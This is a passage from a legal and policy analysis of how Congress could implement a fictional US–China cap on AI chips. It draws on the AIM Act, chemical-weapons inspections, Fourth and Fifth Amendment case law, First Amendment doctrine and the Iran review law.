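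Congress would also have to provide money. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill that would make data centers above 50 megawatts report their environmental effects every year but would authorize no additional funds. If a cap depended on yearly appropriations, Congress could cause it to fail without repealing it, by no longer paying for inspectors. A fee of $10 per allowance would raise $100 million a year, but the statute would have to let the agency spend it without a new appropriation.

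The main choice on state law is whether federal rules set a minimum or replace state rules altogether. The same dispute has arisen over the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of AI developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that the original bill would have barred states from imposing certain new duties on developers, while a later outline would override only weaker state rules. A cap can also leave stricter state rules in place, because the United States would still be under its ceiling if, for example, Ohio banned new data centers. An allowance should let a company hold a chip somewhere in the country without overriding a town's decision about where data centers may go.

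### How the AIM Act capped refrigerant gases

The AIM Act covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that strongly warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer. Countries agreed to reduce them in 2016, in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer. President Donald Trump signed the AIM Act in December 2020 as part of a large spending law. The Senate did not approve the Kigali Amendment until September 2022, by a vote of 69–27.

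The statute starts from a baseline calculated from past production and use, and lowers the ceiling in steps.

| Years | Ceiling as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 90% |
| 2024–2028 | 60% |
| 2029–2033 | 30% |
| 2034–2035 | 20% |
| 2036 onward | 15% |

HFCs differ greatly in how much they warm the climate, so Congress put a conversion table in the statute. A company needs more allowances per kilogram to make a gas that causes more warming. H100-equivalents would similarly put chips of different speeds on a common scale.

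Congress left the EPA to divide allowances among companies and gave it 270 days to write the rules. The EPA based most allowances on each company's past production or imports and reserved some for new importers. Companies received their first allowances for 2022, about a year after the law passed. Companies can trade allowances, but the seller normally loses an extra 5% of the amount sold, which lowers total production a little with each sale. Congress should leave that rule out of a compute cap, since it would gradually push the American ceiling below China's.

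The AIM Act also reserves allowances for certain uses, including asthma inhalers, some military equipment and semiconductor etching. A compute law could similarly reserve part of the 10 million for hospitals or the armed forces. This would not threaten the agreement, because the chips would still count toward the ceiling. The AIM Act also states that an allowance is not a property right, which could matter if a company later demanded compensation for a smaller quota.

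Passing the domestic law first made the treaty vote easier. When senators voted for Kigali in 2022, American companies already had to meet the limits, and many of them had supported both measures. With compute, the same order would be riskier for the United States because it would be cutting its companies' capacity before China had promised anything. Congress could avoid this by passing the quotas early but delaying their effect until the president certified that the agreement was in force and that China had admitted inspectors.

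The AIM Act is a limited comparison because it restricts how much new gas companies may make or import each year, without requiring anyone to give up a working refrigerator. The fictional cap would take 2 million working chips out of use, so it would face more immediate political opposition.

### Changing the ceiling after Congress has voted

AI may change enough during the agreement's five years that the two governments want to change the ceiling. If a joint US–China commission voted in the third year to lower it from 10 million to 9 million, the vote would probably not legally bind American companies.

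In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington considered a similar decision under the Montreal Protocol. The protocol phased out methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, but let the parties approve exemptions for critical uses. In 2004 they approved a US exemption of 8,942 metric tons for 2005, of which up to 7,659 tons could be newly made or imported. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions by allowing new production before farmers had used up existing stocks.

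The court ruled against the group. It held that the parties' later decisions were political commitments between governments, not law that American courts could enforce. If they were enforceable law, the court reasoned, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional problems. The court read the Clean Air Act and the treaty in a way that avoided deciding whether Congress could ever hand over that power.

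Congress could avoid the difficulty by making an American official responsible for changing the ceiling. It did something similar in the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to speed up the phaseout of an ozone-depleting substance if the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopt a faster schedule. For compute, the statute could require the secretary of commerce to lower the ceiling after a joint decision, but only after finding that China had adopted the same limit. The secretary could not lower it below 8 million. With a ceiling of 9 million, the pro rata quotas would be 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 million. The companies could challenge the secretary's decision in an American court.

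Challengers would probably argue that Congress had delegated too much power. The Supreme Court's test is whether Congress gave an official an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down very few laws on this ground, and none since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telephone companies pay into the fund at a rate the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets every three months. The law set no maximum amount, but six justices found enough guidance in its description of which services and people the fund should support.

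The challengers also argued that the FCC had handed public power to a private nonprofit, which forecasts how much money the fund will need. The Court disagreed because the nonprofit is subordinate to the FCC, which makes the final decision. The comparison is imperfect because a US–China commission would not be subordinate to the Commerce Department. Still, the arrangement would be legally safer if the secretary treated the commission's vote as a recommendation and could reject it.

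A range of 8 to 10 million gives the secretary much less freedom than the FCC has. Justice Neil Gorsuch called for a stricter test in a dissent that Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, but even that test might let an official apply a numerical limit that Congress had chosen.

Letting an agency divide the allowances is a separate delegation of power. In *IGas Holdings v. EPA* (2025), companies challenged such a delegation, claiming that the AIM Act gave the EPA no real guidance on how to divide HFC allowances. The appeals court in Washington rejected the claim. The court relied partly on the older ozone program, which was Congress's model for the law and had distributed allowances by past market share. For compute, Congress could remove most of the doubt about the delegation by writing the pro rata formula into the statute.

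### How inspectors got into private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires inspections of ordinary factories, because many industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. The United States took years to let inspectors into its private plants.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| United States signs the convention | January 13, 1993 |
| Senate consents, 74–26 | April 24, 1997 |
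| Convention takes effect | April 29, 1997 |
| Congress passes the implementing statute | October 21, 1998 |
| State Department publishes its final rule on samples and inspections | December 30, 1999 |

The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years after the United States signed it, and Congress took another 18 months to enact the implementing statute. Earlier in 1998, President Bill Clinton had vetoed a bill that combined a version of the statute with sanctions over missile technology for Iran. The statute passed as part of a huge spending law. The State Department's *Chemical Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1999) gave companies detailed rules 14 months later. Inspections of private plants began in 2000, three years after the United States had joined the convention.

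A delay of that length would use up more than half of a five-year compute agreement. Drafting the statute and the agency's rules during the negotiations would be safer.

The inspection procedures in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* are a useful model. The government must notify a plant's owner in writing before an inspection, and inspectors enter with the owner's consent or a warrant. An FBI agent accompanies them, but employees of the EPA and the workplace safety agency may not, which reassures owners that a weapons inspection will not turn into a search for other violations. Inspectors may not examine pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the convention requires it.

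Many plants also have a facility agreement, which lists the areas, equipment, computers and records that inspectors may and may not examine. The owner can help prepare for its negotiation. For a data center, the agreement might let inspectors walk the aisles, read serial numbers and check power records, but keep them away from customers' data and AI model files. This separation is easier under a stock ceiling than it would be under a limit on training, because inspectors need to know only how many chips there are, not what each is doing.

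The same statute contains two exceptions that China would not want in a compute law. One concerns challenge inspections, which one country can demand at short notice when it suspects another of cheating. The convention lets the inspected country protect sensitive equipment, for instance by covering it, but not refuse the inspection. Congress nevertheless let the president deny any request that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States" (quoted in Counsel Stack's *National security exception*).

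The other exception forbids inspectors to send samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. The Senate had already made this a condition of its consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the convention objected to both exceptions because other countries might copy them and weaken inspections everywhere. They had hoped to revise the bill in House-Senate negotiations, but none took place because Congress added the text to the spending law unchanged.

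No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how much damage the president's power to refuse one would do. Refusals would matter more under a compute cap with only two parties. If the president closed a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents to Chinese inspectors, they could confirm at most 9.5 million of the permitted 10 million, and China could close one of its own sites in response. One compromise would let each government close a few declared military sites but count each as holding the most chips its power supply could support. A closed 300-megawatt site would then count as about 300,000 H100-equivalents toward the national ceiling, regardless of how many it held.

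### Ending the quotas if China cheats

The two model laws differ in how closely they depend on an international agreement. To get a warrant for a routine chemical inspection, the government must show that the Chemical Weapons Convention is in force for the United States. The AIM Act contains no such link to the Kigali Amendment, so its ceilings would remain in force if the United States withdrew.

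American companies would want their quotas to end as soon as China broke its promise, but Congress would need to define a breach carefully. If Chinese holdings reached 10.1 million H100-equivalents because of a counting error, ending the cap would be an overreaction. The statute could let the American ceiling rise to match a small excess and suspend the quotas only if the excess were large, such as 500,000 H100-equivalents, or if China had shut inspectors out for 60 days.

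The president would probably make the finding, since he has the intelligence reports. Congress has long passed laws that depend on a presidential finding. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from countries he found to be treating American exports unfairly. A president might still ignore a breach to protect relations with Beijing, or exaggerate one to please the companies. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring him to explain his decision in writing and give the intelligence committees the evidence behind it.

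### Bills to pause data centers or AI training

Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would restrict data centers or advanced AI, but none of the four below would limit the number of chips in the country.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main restriction | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Sen. Sanders; Rep. Ocasio-Cortez | No construction or upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes other AI laws | Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce, and Foreign Affairs |
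| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sen. Sanders; Rep. Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Senate Commerce; House Oversight |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Hawley and Blumenthal | Mandatory federal testing of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Senate Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps. Lieu and Moran | Emergency slowdown or shutdown orders after a serious incident | House Homeland Security |

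Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version in June. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by her office, lists nine Democratic cosponsors. Under the bill, construction could resume only after Congress passed laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains from AI, electricity bills and the environment, and one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium. The energy secretary could use subpoenas and inspections to check compliance.

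In the example, a moratorium would slow the rush to buy chips before a cap, but it would not remove any of the 12 million. The bill would also block the American side of the bargain with China, because it would prohibit exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. The American laws it describes include guarantees that communities can reject new data centers and that those data centers create union jobs. China is unlikely to pass laws like that, so Congress would have to write an exception for chip relief.

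The superintelligence bill restricts training more but has fewer provisions on hardware. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Developers could operate only under a federal charter, and regulators would have unrestricted access to their systems, employees and buildings, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could still own any number of chips and use them to run finished models. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in a statement announcing the bill that it would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. This makes the bill the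 most obvious place to add a compute cap.

The bills also differ on who could change a threshold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have the secretary of the new department adjust it every year. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it, as Congress Docket explains. Requiring congressional approval would remove any doubt about delegation, but a new threshold could wait for months behind other legislation.

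Support for restricting data centers grew after the November elections. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026), and leading House Democrats did the same a few days later, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But much of this opposition is about electricity bills, noise and water. A voter who wants a data center kept out of her county may not care whether the national total is 10 or 12 million, and may care even less about an agreement with China.

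All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Before then, Congress may pass a law that makes a cap agreement harder. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders of both parties in the House want chip export restrictions in the annual defense bill. One candidate for inclusion, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If it became law, the president could no longer grant full chip relief through the Commerce Department alone, and the statute imposing the cap would also have to lift the ban.

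## Constitutional rights of data center owners

Owners could challenge even a carefully written cap statute under the Bill of Rights, and the government could not defeat those lawsuits by pointing to its promise to China.

Justice Hugo Black wrote in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no agreement with a foreign country can give any branch of government power free from the Constitution's restraints. An executive agreement with Britain had let US military courts try the families of service members stationed there, and a court-martial convicted Clarice Covert, without a jury, of murdering her husband, an American sergeant. The Supreme Court held that the military could not try civilian dependents for capital crimes in peacetime. Black saw no conflict with *Missouri v. Holland*, because the migratory bird treaty in that case had raised only the question of powers reserved to the states.

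Only three justices joined Black's opinion, but a majority endorsed the principle in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). The Court struck down a District of Columbia ban on signs criticizing foreign governments near their embassies, although the ban's defenders said it served the country's duty under international law to protect diplomats' dignity.

The same constitutional limits apply to a Senate-approved treaty, an agreement approved by both houses and an agreement made by the president alone. These limits also matter to China, because the United States would be in breach if the text promised immediate access to data centers and an American judge refused to allow it.

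### Warrants for surprise inspections

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. At business premises, officials usually need the owner's consent or a warrant.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for the president of an electrical and plumbing company who had refused to let a federal safety inspector into the employees' area without a warrant. A federal statute allowed inspectors to enter "without delay." Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process.

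The warrant the Court required is fairly easy to get. The government has to show only that it chose the site under reasonable standards set by a legislature or agency, even if it does not suspect a violation. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner, so inspectors can arrive by surprise.

The main exception to the warrant requirement covers "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that had uncovered stolen cars, and it set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by making clear to owners who may inspect and by limiting the time, place and scope of inspections.

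The Court read the exception more narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest records on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court held 5–4 that owners must first have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years (liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards), and it declined to add hotels because they are not "intrinsically dangerous." Little concluded in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the Court appeared to have restricted its earlier doctrine. The Court cited Google's brief supporting the hotels when it warned that a looser test could cover almost any business.

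The Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015) reported that the ruling did not affect hotels' duty to keep guest records, so a compute statute could still require data center owners to keep a register of their chips.

It is uncertain whether AI data centers count as closely regulated. In *Burger* the Court repeated an earlier observation that a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, need not have a long history of regulation to qualify. A cap statute with licenses, registration and quarterly reports would also resemble the New York junkyard law in that case. But in *Patel* the Court praised Los Angeles for not arguing that the challenged law itself made hotels closely regulated, which suggests that Congress could not create the exception just by passing the cap. Much of the work in a data center is no more dangerous than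 running a hotel. Three of the five justices in the *Patel* majority have since left the Court, so the exception might widen again.

Congress would gain little by relying on the *Burger* exception, which allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses. Surprise mattered in *Burger* because stolen parts can pass through a junkyard quickly. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a site with 50,000 H100s holds more than 800 tonnes of servers. A company that turned inspectors away could not remove the servers in the few hours a judge might need to rule. It could delete records more easily, but the Supreme Court said in *Patel* that officers who reasonably suspect tampering can guard records until a hearing.

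Suppose two Chinese inspectors and several Commerce Department officials arrive unannounced at a data center in Virginia. The department chose the site at random from the register and obtained a warrant the day before. The warrant says that the Chinese inspectors will take part and limits the team to counting chips and reading serial numbers. The owner would probably have to let the whole team in.

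Naming the foreign inspectors in the warrant is important. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), the Supreme Court held that police carrying out a warrant in a home violate the Fourth Amendment if they bring journalists who are not helping to carry it out. Chinese inspectors would be helping to carry out the data center warrant if they counted chips, but not if they began opening customers' files.

Searches of unregistered sites are harder to justify. If China named a warehouse in Texas where it suspected 20,000 chips were hidden, random selection could not justify a search. Satellite images or electricity records might persuade a judge, but an unsupported accusation probably would not. China might also refuse to reveal how it had learned about the site.

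The safest draft would require a warrant whenever an owner refused entry, and the agreement would allow 48 hours to obtain one while inspectors watched the exits. This would barely hinder inspections at large registered sites. At small hidden sites, inspectors would lose some of the element of surprise and would have to drop some suspicions for lack of evidence to support a warrant.

### Idling 800,000 chips

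The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A company that proved a taking would normally receive money, not an order blocking the law, so property claims are a greater risk to the government's budget than to the cap itself.

If the government physically takes property, it must pay the owner, however good its reasons are. If it only restricts how an owner may use property, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than 50 stories above the station. The Supreme Court ruled for the city 6–3 after considering the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

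The largest company in the fictional example would have to idle 800,000 of its 4.8 million H100-equivalents. If each earns $5,000 a year, the company would lose $4 billion a year, or $20 billion over five years.

The government would answer that the relevant property is the whole fleet, of which the company keeps five-sixths. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court considered the owner's whole property and cited earlier cases in which owners had lost 75% or more of their property's value without compensation. Scarcity would also reduce the company's loss. If the cap raised the rental price of computing by 20%, the company's remaining 4 million chips would bring in as much revenue as 4.8 million had before. The company could also choose which chips to idle and would presumably start with the oldest.

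The company's argument about expectations is stronger, because it bought the chips lawfully when there was no American limit on how many it could own. But the Supreme Court remarked in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of commercial goods should expect new regulation, which might even make the goods worthless. The company's argument would be weak for chips bought after the two governments signed the agreement.

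On the character of the action, the cap cuts every large owner by the same fraction, and the government does not use the idled chips itself. The company would argue that four firms were paying for a benefit to the whole country. A wartime case favors the government. In 1942, federal officials ordered many gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more urgent mining. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied the owners compensation, largely because the government had never taken over the mines. Judges might defer less to the government over a peacetime agreement with China.

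The five-year limit is a weaker defense against a takings claim than it seems. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because land recovers its value when a ban ends. AI chips do not recover theirs, and since companies write off a server over about six years, five years of idleness would use up most of that period.

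Even so, the company would probably lose under *Penn Central*, mainly because it could keep using most of its fleet. Tradable allowances would strengthen the government's case. In *Penn Central*, the owner of Grand Central could transfer its unused building rights to other sites, and the Court counted this in the city's favor. Buying 300,000 allowances at $3,000 each would cut the company's yearly loss from $4 billion to $3.4 billion. However, trading would add to inspectors' work, because they would have to track trades as well as chips.

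Congress should also avoid shutting down particular sites. Closing a small company's only data center could end its business, while a proportional cut would leave it with most of its chips.

### Confiscating them instead

The result changes if federal officials take the 800,000 chips away.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a program that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop to keep prices stable. In one season the government demanded 47%. Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and processed raisins in California, refused, and officials fined them almost $700,000. Eight justices agreed that the demand was a physical taking, even though raisins are movable goods, not land. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that a limit on production might have cost growers just as much without being a physical taking.

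The same distinction would apply to chips, and some ways of enforcing a cap would come close to confiscation.

| What the law requires for the 800,000 chips | How a court would probably treat it | Likely compensation |
|---|---|---|
| The company unplugs them and may keep or sell them | Restriction on use, under *Penn Central* | None |
| The company dismantles them | Unclear, because nobody receives the chips | None, or their market value |
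| Officials lock them in government-controlled storage | Probably a physical taking | Rent, or their market value |
| Officials take ownership | Physical taking | Their market value |

Whether forced dismantling is a taking is a close question. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim over Maryland's ban on certain gun accessories, partly because the state had not required owners to give the devices to the government or anyone else. But if the federal government ordered an owner to destroy working property, a judge might find *Horne* the better comparison.

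At MIRI's price for new chips, the 800,000 chips would cost the government about $25 billion, but most would be second-hand, so the bill might be half that. All four companies' 2 million surplus chips would cost $31 billion to $62 billion. To raise that much in five years, the government would have to charge a yearly fee of $620 to $1,240 on each of 10 million allowances.

Letting companies keep surplus chips unplugged in their own buildings would cost taxpayers the least, but those chips would also be the easiest to reconnect. Inspectors would need to return often, or install cameras and tamper-evident seals.

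### Access and trade secrets

Frequent visits also raise the question of whether the government has taken property and owes compensation. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that California had taken farmers' right to keep people out by letting union organizers onto their farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Chief Justice Roberts added that ordinary government inspections would generally remain lawful without payment, especially when they were a reasonable condition of a license.

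Periodic chip counts fit that description if Congress makes them part of the license to hold more than 100 H100-equivalents. A permanent desk for a Chinese inspector or a government camera fixed to the wall might not. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Court required compensation for even a small permanent installation, a cable television box and wires on an apartment building. Congress could avoid the argument by paying rent for the desk and the wall space, which would cost very little compared with the value of continuous monitoring.

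The government could owe more compensation if it uses or discloses data center owners' confidential information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the chemical company objected to the EPA's use and disclosure of data it had submitted to register its pesticides. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but the result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978 the law told companies how the agency might use and disclose their data, so Monsanto had no takings claim over data it submitted on those terms in exchange for permission to sell pesticides.

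A vague promise to protect companies' secrets would therefore be the worst draft, because each leak could lead to a claim for compensation. Congress should instead list exactly what will go to China, such as the number of chips, their models and their serial numbers. But *Monsanto* would give the government less protection for chips that companies already own, because companies would have to register those chips to keep using them, and in *Horne* the Court refused to treat permission to carry on an ordinary business as a special benefit that the government can trade for property.

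Custom chips, such as those Google designs, are the most difficult case because the agency would need to know how fast they are to convert them into H100-equivalents. The agency could assign a deliberately high rating based on public information and let an owner submit test results to get a lower one. Suppose a company had 500,000 custom chips with a default rating of 1.5. They would use 750,000 allowances. If the company showed that the correct rating was 1.2, they would use only 600,000, and the company would have disclosed the information voluntarily in return for 150,000 allowances. If it preferred secrecy, those 150,000 allowances would be wasted from the US ceiling.

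Inspections would still leak some confidential information. The chemical weapons statute lets owners sue the United States over international inspectors' actions, and Congress could include a similar clause in legislation implementing a compute agreement. Taxpayers would then pay for losses from Chinese espionage, but companies would have less reason to contest every inspection.

### Is a limit on chips a limit on speech?

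Mark and Scher treat AI hardware as outside the First Amendment but think that much of the work done with it is protected. They rely partly on a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government license to publish his encryption program abroad. Federal judges in California ruled in the 1990s that source code, the text programmers write and read, could be protected speech, but those rulings do not bind other courts. By analogy, Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, discuss and teach them. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because weights are instructions to a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas.

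| Restriction | Probable treatment | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips a company holds | Not speech, or only an indirect burden on it | At most, an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech |
| License to train or release a model | Administrative prior restraint, if models are speech | Clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, with the burden on the government |
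| Secrecy order on AI research | Classic prior restraint | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm |

A prior restraint is an order or rule that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume that the classic kind is unconstitutional.

A limit on hardware can also limit speech. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted each publisher's first $100,000 of purchases a year, so only a few large papers paid. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the tax violated the First Amendment. A cloud company could argue that AI depends on chips as newspapers depend on paper and ink, and that a cap that exempts small owners would also fall on a few large firms.

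The comparison is weak because Minnesota had singled out the press. AI chips also forecast weather, screen drugs and detect credit card fraud, and a law based only on the number of chips applies regardless of what anyone says with them. A court that accepted some burden on speech would probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which upheld a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, a law must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than that purpose requires. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied a similar test and upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though about 170 million Americans used the app. A company that could still use 4 million chips to train and publish whatever it liked would have a weaker case than TikTok did.

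Congress could lose this advantage if it defined the cap by use. A cap on chips "used to generate political text", for example, would invite strict scrutiny. Reserving allowances for hospitals is much safer because it depends on who needs computing, not on the views anyone expresses.

Limits on research raise a separate First Amendment question. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict some AI research as well as training, to slow improvements in algorithms. Mark and Scher point to the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. But they found only one case that directly tested this rule against the First Amendment. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar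 information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

The government would have a harder time justifying a prior restraint on AI research than it did in the *Progressive* case. Everyone in that case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher (2025) found no comparable demonstration for AI and no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks. A secrecy law would have to identify narrow categories of dangerous findings and let researchers challenge each order quickly. Even then, the government might have to discuss the secret in court to enforce an order.

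Leaving research out of the statute removes most of the First Amendment risk but allows better algorithms to weaken the cap every year. If they halved the computing needed for a given result each year, 10 million chips at the end of the agreement could do what 320 million could have done at the start. Lowering the ceiling to 8 million would offset only about four months of that progress. Congress could instead require licenses for very large training runs, and courts would probably uphold the requirement if the agency decided quickly and under clear standards. But inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing, so companies would have to disclose far more than serial numbers.

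## Congressional review laws and the Iran precedent

A review law requires the president to send an agreement to Congress and wait a set period before carrying out the US side of it, even if he does not ask Congress to approve it. In the fictional compute agreement, chip relief is the part a president can usually deliver alone, so a review law would mainly delay or block that relief. The best-known model is the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, or INARA.

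### What INARA requires

INARA covers any agreement related to Iran's nuclear program that commits the United States to act, "regardless of the form it takes" and whether or not it is legally binding. It also covers annexes, side agreements and technical understandings.

The president must send an agreement with Iran to congressional leaders and several committees within five calendar days of reaching it. He must include a report from the secretary of state on whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance. The secretary must assume that Iran could hide violations by any means the agreement does not expressly prohibit. A similar report on the fictional agreement would have to estimate how many H100-equivalents China could hide from inspectors.

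Congress then has 30 calendar days to review the agreement. Until the review ends, the president may not waive or reduce sanctions that Congress imposed by statute. He can start giving relief immediately if Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval, or once the period ends if Congress does nothing. If Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval, he can't give any.

When both houses pass a disapproval resolution, the freeze continues for up to 12 days while the president decides whether to veto the resolution. A veto extends the freeze for another 10 days so that Congress can try to override the veto.

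| Stage | Most deals | A deal sent between July 10 and September 7, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the documents | 5 days | 5 days |
| Review | 30 days | 60 days |
| After both houses pass a disapproval resolution | 12 days | 12 days |
| After a veto | 10 days | 10 days |
| Longest total | 57 days | 87 days |

The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015) explains that congressional disapproval would have stopped only the sanctions relief, without cancelling the agreement itself. Iran would almost certainly have abandoned the deal as a result, however.

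Congress would need to change the wording of the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) to cover chip controls on China. INARA's freeze applies to "statutory sanctions," but the Commerce Department sets most chip controls by regulation. A freeze that covered only statutory restrictions might leave the department free to relax its own rules. A chip version should name every route to relief, including new licenses, changes to licensing policy and exceptions for particular buyers.

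### Why blocking a deal takes two-thirds of both houses

Many statutes once let one or both houses of Congress cancel an executive decision by a vote that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court struck down this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because of the hardship it would cause him. The law let either house of Congress overrule such a decision, and in December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people. The Supreme Court ruled for Chadha, 7–2. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House's action changed people's legal rights and therefore required a vote in both houses and a chance for the president to veto it. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that nearly 200 statutes contained similar provisions and that Congress needed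 them to control the powers it delegated.

Congress later rewrote its review laws for arms sales and nuclear cooperation to use joint resolutions, which the president can veto. A president will normally veto a resolution against his own agreement, so opponents need two-thirds of each house to block the agreement. If everyone votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators. In 2019, for example, both houses passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Donald Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

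### How the 2015 Iran deal survived

The Senate passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) 98–1 and the House passed it 400–25, as Jonas and Davidson recount in *A Sheep in Wolf's Clothing* (2022). President Barack Obama had threatened to veto an earlier version but signed the final one in May 2015. The Iran deal, which followed on July 14, limited Iran's nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. It was a nonbinding political commitment that no government signed. Jonas and Davidson think Obama chose this form because he could not have won the votes for a treaty or even for approval by both houses. He could deliver the relief without new legislation because existing statutes let him temporarily waive many of the sanctions if he found that doing so was in the national interest.

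Obama sent the documents to Congress on July 19, and the 60-day review ran through September 17. Republicans controlled both houses, and most members opposed the deal.

| Vote in September 2015 | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Senate: end debate on disapproval | 58–42 | Failed, two votes short of 60 |
| House: declare that the review period had not begun | 245–186 | Passed, but had no direct legal effect |
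| House: approve the deal | 162–269 | Failed |
| House: bar sanctions relief until January 21, 2017 | 247–186 | Passed the House only |

INARA did not protect a disapproval resolution from a filibuster, so 42 senators blocked a vote on it and Obama never had to use his veto. A veto would probably have been sustained anyway, since that required only 34 senators. In the House, the 269 members who voted against approving the deal were 19 short of two-thirds of those voting.

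A dispute over missing documents led the House to declare that the review had not begun. Iran had made separate arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspection body, about inspections and Iran's past nuclear work. The Obama administration did not give Congress the texts and said it did not have them. Supporters of the deal could argue that INARA covered only agreements that included or committed the United States. Eugene Kontorovich, a law professor, pointed out that INARA specifically exempted a joint statement by Iran and the European Union. He argued that Congress would hardly have needed that exemption if INARA already excluded agreements that did not involve the United States.

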